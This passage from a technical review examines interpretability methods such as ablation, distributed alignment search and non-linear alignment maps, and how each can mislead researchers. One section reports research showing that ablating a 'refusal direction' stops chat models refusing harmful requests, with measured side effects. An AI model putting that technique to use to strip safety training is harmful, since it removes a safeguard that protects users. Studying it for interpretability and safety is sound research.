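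Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of head L0H2's output remained in the residual stream as it passed through the network. The fraction was close to 1 until the attention heads of the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers prevented these heads from reading L0H2's output, the fraction stayed at 0.91. The heads were therefore responding to L0H2 rather than opposing it by coincidence.

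Erasure can mislead researchers who look only at what a head writes. When a sentence about a cupboard ends "either on the top or on the", L0H2's output appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But this preference appeared just as strong when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The apparent contribution therefore did not depend on the cupboard sentence, and later heads would largely cancel it anyway.

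If the network reuses the cleared directions, which Janiak and colleagues did not show, ablating an erasing head could lead a researcher to credit it with the wrong function. Suppose an early head writes variable *A* along a direction, a second head removes it, and a third writes variable *B* there. With the second head ablated, later layers receive *A* + *B* instead of *B*. Tasks that use *B* fail, and the researcher may conclude that the second head computes *B*, although it only removes *A*. This sharing is linear at each layer, so checking each layer for a non-linear code would not reveal the problem.

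More recent evidence suggests that partial erasure is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern develops during training and is strongest in the first two thirds of a model. It is absent from GPT-2, the model researchers have most often used to test ablation methods.

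The reversal is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions. Where the layer opposed the previous one, it almost completely cancelled some of the previous layer's strongest directions and reinforced others. They suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

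Patrawala and colleagues also changed the size of one layer's contribution and measured the next layer's response. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed it entirely, the next layer often began to write in the direction of the missing contribution, especially in early layers. They caution that this may be a separate kind of self-repair, because complete removal creates states the model does not normally encounter. In either case, an ablation changes the next layer's output as well as the part under study.

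### Side effects of removing a direction

Researchers often ablate a single direction instead of a whole component. If *u* is a direction of length 1, directional ablation changes an activation *x* to

*x* − (*x* · *u*)·*u*

Directional ablation is zero ablation of a one-dimensional subspace, so it has the same problems with the replacement value as other zero ablations. Researchers usually apply it at every layer and every token position. If the network uses the direction for different variables at different depths, the edit removes them all.

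Refusal is the best-studied example. The difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction whose removal makes many chat models stop refusing. This direction may contain more than refusal. *Centered Ablation* (2026) points out that it can include a component common to all the prompts.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the collateral damage was avoidable. The researchers used gradient descent to find directions that controlled refusal but had little effect on answers to harmless requests. Ablating these directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the mean-difference direction. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

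| Model | No ablation | Mean-difference direction | Optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised directions reduced the damage by 40% on average. Refusal could therefore be removed without that part of the damage, so the mean-difference direction probably also carried something that the test depends on. The remaining damage is harder to explain, because the models may use refusal-related information to answer these questions, or the optimised directions may still overlap with other variables.

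Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular. For example, suppose an activation is *a*·*u* + *b*·*v*, with *u* and *v* perpendicular, and the next layer adds *a*·*v*. The coordinate along *v* is then *a* + *b* after that layer. Ablating *u* before the layer doesn't immediately change the coordinate along *v*, but it reduces the later coordinate from *a* + *b* to *b*. If the layer adds *a*·*b*·*v* instead, the size of the side effect also depends on *b*.

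Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, under which two directions are independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that met this standard. Their results show that researchers can't infer independence from the geometry of a single layer, even in the simpler linear case. Because the results concern linear directions, they do not show that refusal shares a non-linear code with anything else.

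The side effects researchers find also depend on which abilities they test. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, ablating the refusal direction changed the score by at most 2.1 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, whereas ablating a random direction left it at 74.8%.

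*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found larger losses on harder tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Ablation lowered the scores of four reasoning models, with two exceptions, typically by 5–30% of their original value. The study took its directions from activations during the models' written reasoning, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a short multiple-choice test could easily miss damage to longer reasoning.

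Selection can also make directional ablation look more precise than it is. Researchers commonly extract many candidate directions from different layers and positions, then discard those that change the model's behaviour too much on harmless prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the selected direction removed refusal with little loss of ability, but ablating other candidates damaged the model and did not fully remove refusal. Ablating the selected direction does have few side effects, but that doesn't show that a typical mean-difference direction carries only one variable.

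### The case for ablation

Despite these problems, ablation can give strong evidence that a behaviour needs information from part of a network. If replacing an activation with even the best constant substantially damages the behaviour, the behaviour must depend on something in the activation that varies between inputs. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the network encodes the information, which helps when the code is non-linear. In the sign-and-size example, a standard linear probe fails to detect *B*, but if all four values of *h* are equally common, replacing *h* with any constant reduces accuracy on *B* to 50%.

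The result shows that the behaviour needs some information in the subspace, but not which variable it needs. The result also depends on the rest of the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a circuit with three components that output *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁, each either 0 or 1. The circuit combines them by exclusive-or, so the two copies of *x*₁ cancel and the result is always *x*₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, which makes all three seem necessary, but the circuit still works if both copies of *x*₁ are removed.

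The choice of replacement matters little for some purposes, such as finding a circuit, where researchers need to know which components are important but not the exact size of each effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair will rarely hide them, although it may change whether borderline components count as important. Li and Janson's correlations support this for mean and resample ablation, which ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did, while zero ablation agreed less well.

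Zero can be a good replacement value if the network learned during training to treat it as missing information, which dropout can teach. However, Li and Janson point out that dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each component's function harder to identify.

Optimal ablation searches for the constant that best preserves performance, so it may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the extent of self-repair in language models is a reason to check whether it happens.

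Hadad and colleagues use software that proves properties of neural networks to find circuits that stay close to the full model's output for every value the excluded components can take over a specified range of inputs, so they don't have to choose one replacement. On several vision models, circuits found by ordinary sampling failed after tiny changes to the replacement values, while the certified circuits did not. The certificate would hold even if the excluded components used a shared non-linear code, because it covers all the values they can take over that range, whatever variables those values encode.

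## Interchange interventions on subspaces: finding a variable or creating one

Unlike ablation, an interchange intervention can test whether a subspace carries one particular variable. However, researchers often use an optimiser to find the subspace, and it may find one where the intervention produces the predicted output through a path the network doesn't normally use.

### How distributed alignment search chooses a direction

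Suppose a component's activation is *a* on the original input and *s* on the source input, and *v* is a direction of length 1. To patch only that direction, a researcher replaces the coordinate along *v* and keeps everything perpendicular to it:

patched activation = *a* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*a*)·*v*

If *a* is (1, 2) and *s* is (5, 7), patching along (1, 0) gives (5, 2), which combines the source's first number with the original's second. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives (5.5, 6.5), and neither number appears in either input. For a subspace of several dimensions, the formula becomes *a* + *VV*ᵀ(*s* − *a*), where the columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors.

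Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds *v* by gradient descent. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) used DAS to look for the IOI task's position variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Each training step patched pairs of prompts along the current direction, then adjusted the direction to raise the score of the name that the source's position implied relative to the score of the other name. The network stayed unchanged. A few hundred pairs were enough to train the direction. Half of them used the same two names in both prompts and the rest used four different names, so the direction had to work whatever the names were.

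This training scores a direction only by whether patching it gives the right answer, so a direction can score well even if the network doesn't normally store the variable there.

### Two directions that work only together

Makelov and colleagues argue from two conditions that a successful patch must meet. The coordinate along *v* must differ between the two inputs, or the patch changes nothing, and changing that coordinate must be able to affect the output. If the network uses *v* to carry the variable, *v* meets both conditions by itself. But an optimiser can also build *v* by combining two directions that each meet only one of them.

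One of them, *d*, is causally disconnected: its coordinate varies with the variable, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The other, *m*, is dormant, so its coordinate hardly varies on normal inputs but would change the output if forced to another value. Suppose *d* and *m* are perpendicular and have length 1, and let *v* be (*d* + *m*)/√2. If the two inputs differ by δ along *d* and not at all along *m*, then the patch adds

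(δ/2)·*d* + (δ/2)·*m*

The network ignores the first term, which lies along *d*, and responds to the second, which lies along *m*. Patching *d* alone would therefore have no effect, and neither would patching *m* alone, because both inputs have the same value there. Patching *v*, which combines the two directions, turns the inputs' difference along *d* into a change along *m*. That change is δ·cos α·sin α, where α is the angle between *v* and *d*, so it is largest at 45°, when *v* weights *d* and *m* equally.

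Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is therefore disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

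| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching the third unit for every pair of inputs. Patching from *x*′ into *x* gives the hidden units ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), so the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x*, or *x*′. Interchange intervention accuracy would be 100% for both directions. Yet the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit at its old value and sets the second unit to (*x*′ − *x*)/2, although that unit is 0 on every normal input.

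### The test at MLP8

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They chose MLP8, the ninth MLP layer, because it lies between two groups of heads in the IOI circuit. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal to the residual stream, and the Name Movers read it in layer 9 and later. MLP8 receives this signal, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

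MLP8 also has many disconnected directions. A matrix converts the activations of its 3,072 neurons into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

The researchers trained one direction in MLP8's neurons and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template they had not used in training. Each source prompt had the first two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should give the repeated name the higher logit. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% means the two names had equal logits, and how often the model's answer switched to the repeated name.

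| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP8 direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

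Patching all of MLP8 slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. Patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the network's output. As expected from the argument, patching either part alone had little effect. Leaving out the corresponding part of the residual-stream direction barely changed the effect of patching it.

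"Connected" has a weaker meaning for the residual stream, because later components together read all of it and no direction is fully disconnected. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if the three Name Movers use it to compute where they attend. These directions span 192 of the 768 dimensions.

Other measurements support the distinction between the two learned directions. The disconnected part of the MLP8 direction separated the two name orders much better than the connected part did. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects whether the Name Movers attend to "Mary" or "John", compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the S-Inhibition heads had outputs along the residual-stream direction that depended on the order of the names.

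In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained a direction in the neurons of a version of MLP8 with random weights. They left the real layer in place to keep the model working, and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random layer's output. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the real MLP8. The effect therefore doesn't require anything MLP8 learned. A layer in that position only needs to receive the signal and be able to write to the residual stream.

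A larger subspace didn't solve the problem. With 100 dimensions in MLP8, the reduction rose to 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts separately instead of in their learned combination. The corresponding figures for the residual stream were 190% and 200%.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They find it implausible that all these layers take part in the task, since known circuits include only a small share of a model's components.

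### Factual recall and rank-one edits

The same paper reports a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. The researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so that patching from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often succeeded, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction. Patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect.

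This result also bears on ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the output matrix *W* of one MLP layer. ROME makes a rank-one edit, replacing *W* with *W* + *pq*ᵀ, where *p* and *q* are vectors. For an activation *a*, this adds (*q*·*a*)·*p* to the layer's output, whereas patching along *v* adds (*v*·*s* − *v*·*a*)·*Wv*. Both interventions scale a fixed output vector by a number computed from the activation. That number can come from a direction that *W* ignored before the edit.

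The two interventions differ because *v* must have length 1, which limits the size of the change. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a variant that allows any length and replaces the source's coordinate with zero. In layers 20 to 35, it closely matched ROME in the new answer's probability and in how much it changed the layer's output. Without the disconnected part, it achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. They also proved that, conversely, any patch along one direction of an MLP layer has the same effect at that token as some rank-one edit.

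Earlier work had found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The equivalence may explain this, since the edit can create a new path through almost any suitable layer. Makelov and colleagues point out that this isn't a flaw in an editing method, which is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

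Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They disagree with Makelov et al. about what the results mean, but do not dispute the main measurements. In their own IOI experiments, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in MLP8, close to the earlier figures.

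Wu and colleagues begin with the small network, where everyone accepts that the third unit carries the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so directions perpendicular to that vector don't affect the output. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched only the connected part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the full patch's effect, so a test that rejects directions based on a large drop in effect would reject the correct one.

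The 20% figure depends on the length of the connected part, which is about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. When rescaled to that length, the connected part gives an output of 5, which preserves the whole effect. Rescaling therefore makes the accepted direction look better, although Wu and colleagues expected it to look worse.

Even so, the example shows a weakness in the test. The connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way as the third unit's. This part keeps 40% of the full direction's effect without rescaling and 100% with it. The test therefore can't identify the suspicious direction in the network that Makelov and colleagues designed to illustrate it. Without rescaling, the accepted direction even looks worse than the suspicious one.

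Wu and colleagues draw a broader lesson from this. Inputs move the hidden units along (1, 0, 1), and a network's activations can vary in directions that the next layer doesn't use. A direction that faithfully represents a variable can therefore have a large disconnected part. This is also true of real models, so a drop in effect is not sufficient evidence of an illusion. But the evidence against the MLP8 direction is stronger. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace spanned by the connected part, which uses a vector of length 1, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% does not come from shortening the vector. Patching the whole layer and using random weights also gave evidence that doesn't depend on splitting the direction into connected and disconnected parts.

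### Is 4.2% a success or a failure?

Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS did not find anything in MLP8 to explain. GPT-2 small gets the IOI task right about 91.6% of the time, and they had seen accuracies around 85% in a study of Alpaca, a larger language model. By that standard, 4.2% is a failure, and a researcher who required high interchange intervention accuracy would not have claimed that the MLP8 direction carried the position.

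They add that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can be misleading. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by about 50% although the behaviour barely changes. This criticism is fair, but such small differences were not typical here. The average logit difference was about 3.3, which means odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1.

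Makelov and colleagues explain the low accuracy by the fact that several components contribute to the position signal, so changing one of them rarely flips the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, accuracy was 0% for every head, even L8H6, an S-Inhibition head with the largest noising effect of any head in the model. Accuracy was still below 20% when they used L8H6 and L8H10 together.

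With a strict accuracy threshold, researchers would therefore avoid falsely crediting MLP8, but they would also miss a function in L8H6. If they accept partial effects to catch such heads, they need another way to rule out MLP8.

The objection is stronger for factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say this tests the uninteresting hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer. They add that the directions probably wouldn't work for other facts. These patches are therefore poor evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. They still show that a patch can succeed without locating a fact, and the mathematical link to rank-one edits holds whether or not the directions generalise.

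### Two cancelling copies or none

The most basic disagreement is whether a direction like (1, 1, 0)/√2 is less real than the third unit. Wu and colleagues rewrite the small network in rotated coordinates. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes *x* to the output, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes −*x*, and the third unit contributes another *x*, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. On this view, changing the first term is a legitimate way to change what the output copies. The patch then reveals a fact about a distributed representation, and clear examples in language models would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

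Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in the small network. They also accept that MLP8 could contain two representations of the position whose effects cancel, so that patching one would disturb the balance, and that experiments on whole components can't rule this out. But they consider it unlikely, because strong effects should rarely cancel almost exactly and because random weights produce the same result. They also argue that coordinates are less arbitrary in a transformer, where attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. Making the MLP8 direction look natural would mean mixing the activations of different components.

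Whether or not the patch deserves to be called an illusion, it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally relies on MLP8 to pass the position to the Name Movers. If MLP8 contains two cancelling copies, the layer has almost no overall effect on which name the model chooses, and if it contains none, the patch created the effect.

A successful patch therefore shows that a direction can control an output, but other directions may control it too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes the same distinction for circuits. It treats a circuit that flips a behaviour as one way to intervene on that behaviour, unless researchers have ruled out alternatives.

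The two sides have since moved closer. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues still warn that patching a subspace can "fabricate" a variable, but they add that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset.

### When one direction has more effect than the whole activation

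Whole-component patching has since become a more general check on learned directions. It involves no training, so it can't create a path by optimisation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the two methods on 90 tasks in 14 language models.

Their analysis assumes that the output changes roughly linearly with the activation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and original activations, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit of change in each number of the activation. Then

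effect of patching along *v* = (*w*·*v*)(*v*·Δ)

effect of patching the whole activation = *w*·Δ

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the individual effects add up to the whole effect. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect any direction can have is

½(*w*·Δ + ‖*w*‖ × ‖Δ‖)

In Makelov and colleagues' small network, patching the direction with the largest effect changes the output 2.08 times as much as patching the whole activation. Patching that direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 would give an output of about 9.3. An optimiser that only maximises the effect would therefore find this direction rather than the third unit or (1, 1, 0)/√2, which both give exactly 5.

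The IOI results show the same pattern. The MLP8 direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer, but the accepted residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). So a large effect is not a sign that DAS has isolated the variable especially well.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the training objective causes most of the excess. They first patched the final activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps favouring larger effects, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the result was typically within 3% of it.

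Earlier in the network, patching a learned direction can have an effect where patching the whole activation has hardly any. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a film review containing "I cherished it" and had it complete a sentence about the film with a positive or negative word. They patched the activation at "cherished" after layer 10, using reviews of the opposite sentiment as sources. Patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching only the learned direction produced 86%. The learned direction's effect also fell to 9% when they held all later attention patterns at their original values, so the patch had worked mainly by changing where later tokens attended.

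They repeated this comparison at 18,221 places in six small models. At 4,300 of them, patching the learned direction changed the output significantly, but patching the whole activation showed no significant positive effect, even when combined with a patch elsewhere in the same layer. Most of the learned directions' effects at these places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Holding attention fixed reduced their total by 75%.

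These results qualify Makelov and colleagues' advice to search the residual stream because information can't bypass it. That reasoning holds at the last token, where they found their accepted direction, since everything the model uses for its answer must pass through there. But at an earlier token such as "cherished", the model may already have copied the information to other positions. A learned direction can then create a causal path from a position the model has largely stopped using.

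Comparing a direction with the whole activation has limits too. In the small network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so the comparison would not flag it. Tanyel and Ayvaz's method measures how much of the effect the network produces without a learned direction, but they say it can't settle whether an extra effect is an illusion or hidden structure.

### Connecting two unrelated variables

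The dispute so far concerns directions that the network ignores. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the same error can arise when both directions have a normal role in the network. Their method needs one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. They call the combination a parasite feature if the network does not normally connect the two.

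Sutter and colleagues demonstrate this with a false rule of grammar, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model that follows English grammar should complete both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They nevertheless trained an intervention on Pythia-1B that made "are" more likely when they patched from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The intervention used the difference in gender to move the activation along a direction that controls verb number.

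Standard DAS, which only rotates the activation, had some effect on this task but worked less well. The stronger result required a slightly more flexible linear map, which rotates the activation and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. Replacing one new coordinate then changes the activation by

(*r*·*s* − *r*·*a*)·*c*

where *r* is the direction that the intervention reads and *c* the direction that it writes. A rotation requires *r* and *c* to be the same. The more flexible map requires only that *r*·*c* equal 1, so it can read mainly gender and write mainly verb number. It can also amplify a small difference into a large change.

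The second task is more realistic, because researchers had already suggested its variable as a plausible part of the computation. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a carry variable that records whether the last digits sum to more than 9. Changing that variable in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable, but interventions using the more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy in some layers.

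To see why the intervention worked, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional space. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. In a genuine case, where a subject's number controls its verb's number, the inputs lay in the regions that produced their normal outputs. Removing the two-dimensional space for addition lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average.

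This suggests that the model doesn't need the space for addition, although other components could have compensated for its removal. Sutter and colleagues also lack a precise general test for whether two directions are causally unrelated. This is easy to judge for gender and verb number, but harder for addition, where some part of the model must use information about carrying.

Their work still gives a stronger answer to the objection about disconnected directions. A faithful representation may well have a part that the next layer ignores, as Wu and colleagues argue. But the gender intervention is wrong whatever the angle between the two directions, because the model doesn't use a subject's gender to choose a singular or plural verb. Giving each variable its own subspace would not prevent this error, since the intervention can connect two separate subspaces.

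### What carries over to a shared non-linear code

None of these experiments shows the effect in a known shared non-linear code. The small network is linear and carries only one variable. The MLP8 result comes from a non-linear network, but the argument there concerns linear directions and a linear output matrix. Researchers can avoid the error in both cases by choosing a better direction, whereas no fixed direction is right in a shared non-linear code.

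The cases do have two things in common. An optimiser trained only on outputs can't distinguish the network's own path from another path that produces the same outputs. Replacing part of an activation can also take it off-distribution, as with (3, 2, 1) in the small network, and this shift may activate hidden pathways of the kind Grant and colleagues describe.

In the small repeat-task networks, however, linear DAS missed the variables instead of creating false ones. One likely reason is that the task was much harder to imitate. To reverse a binary variable such as name position, a patch only has to push the output toward one of two answers. In the repeat task, it had to produce the correct token out of 30 at each chosen position and leave the tokens at all other positions unchanged. The risk of false credit should therefore be greatest when a variable has few values and the test checks only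 one output.

Splitting a direction into connected and disconnected parts would not work well on a non-linear code. The split relies on the reader being linear, so that moving along a direction either always changes its output or never does. In the sign-and-size example, the sign reader's output stays the same when *h* goes from 1 to 2 but changes when *h* goes from 1 to −1, so whether the direction appears connected depends on which values the researcher tries.

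Comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole activation doesn't require the variable to be encoded linearly. But as with any whole-activation patch, the source input must differ from the original only in the variable being tested.

The carry experiment also shows how missing a function could lead a researcher to credit a subspace with a function it doesn't have. A researcher who finds no linear subspace for a variable may suspect a non-linear code and try a more flexible alignment map. If that map succeeds, the result will look like evidence for the non-linear code, but the map could also have succeeded by connecting unrelated directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened with a map that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation and still linear.

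## Non-linear alignment maps: separating the variables at the cost of proof

When variables share a subspace through a non-linear code, no rotation gives each of them its own coordinates. Researchers can instead use a non-linear alignment map to separate the variables before swapping their values. But a sufficiently flexible map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't.

### When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

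The theory behind interchange interventions is causal abstraction, which treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models of the same process. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if researchers can translate network states into algorithm states in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

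Versions of the theory differ in which translations they allow. Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for each of the algorithm's variables. Distributed abstraction first applies an alignment map to each layer, then requires a separate group of the new coordinates for each variable. In practice, researchers swap in only values that real inputs produce.

The map must be non-linear but still invertible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel used a reversible residual network, or RevNet. It splits the activation into two halves, *p* and *q*, and each of its layers computes

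*p*′ = *p* + *F*(*q*)

*q*′ = *q* + *G*(*p*′)

*F* and *G* can be ordinary neural networks that have no inverse. Subtracting *G*(*p*′) from *q*′ recovers *q*, and then subtracting *F*(*q*) from *p*′ recovers *p*, which undoes the layer.

In a constructed example, a network stores two variables, *a* and *b*, as (*a* + *b*², *b*). The original input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so its activation is (5, 2). The source has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so its activation is (4, 1). Replacing the original's first number with the source's gives (4, 2), which means *a* = 0, a value that neither input had. A RevNet layer with *F*(*q*) = −*q*² and *G* = 0 turns the two activations into (1, 2) and (3, 1). The same swap now gives (3, 2), and inverting the layer gives (7, 2), which has the source's *a* and the original's *b*. No linear map does this for all values of *a* and *b*.

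### Why a flexible enough map always succeeds

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that for almost any network and any algorithm, some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
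- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, the paper proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second one with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

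The proof builds the map in two steps. It first relabels the activations that normal inputs produce, so that each coordinate alone identifies the entire input. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. Suppose one input's activation becomes (1, 1) and another's becomes (2, 2). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 1) with that of (2, 2) gives (2, 1), which no normal input produces.

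The second step sets which activation (2, 1) stands for. The pair identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. If that output is "John", the map converts (2, 1) into an unused activation that makes the network output "John". For an algorithm that would output "Mary", the map would use a different activation.

The network passes the test because the map computes the algorithm's answer in advance. The swapped coordinate identifies the whole input, so it doesn't isolate a variable. The theorem covers both networks with shared codes and networks with separate subspaces, so a researcher can't infer from an unrestricted map's perfect score which kind of code a network uses.

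The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. The researchers describe the constructed map as an extreme form of overfitting, so the practical risk depends on what trained maps do.

### High scores from untrained networks

The researchers first tested a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. Each input contained four vectors of four numbers. The task was to check whether the first two vectors were equal and whether the last two were equal, then output yes if those two answers matched and no if they didn't. The network was right more than 99% of the time.

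They compared three algorithms that store different variables on the way to the answer. They also compared three maps: one that left the neurons unchanged, a linear map like the one in DAS, and a ten-layer RevNet.

| What the algorithm stores | Neurons as they are | Linear map | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | Generally the lowest accuracy | Accuracy falls substantially in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
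| The first equality only | Generally the lowest accuracy | Accuracy falls substantially in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| A copy of the first vector | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

A researcher using only the linear map might conclude that the third layer no longer holds the equalities separately, but that difference between layers disappears with the RevNet.

Even the RevNet failed in the last row, probably because it was too small for the task, so the result need not contradict the theorem. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had not lost the first vector. When they trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. In the third layer, the closest activations with the same two equalities were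 about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for activations whose equalities differed. To copy the first vector, the map would have had to separate points that the network had placed very close together.

The most flexible map also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. As training progressed, simpler maps reached higher scores too.

The researchers then tested Pythia language models on the IOI task, using a version of the algorithm whose only variable is whether the first or the second name appears again. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet with a RevNet as the alignment map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for untrained models of every size. Accuracy was lower, but the maps still aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do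 the task. The researchers suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

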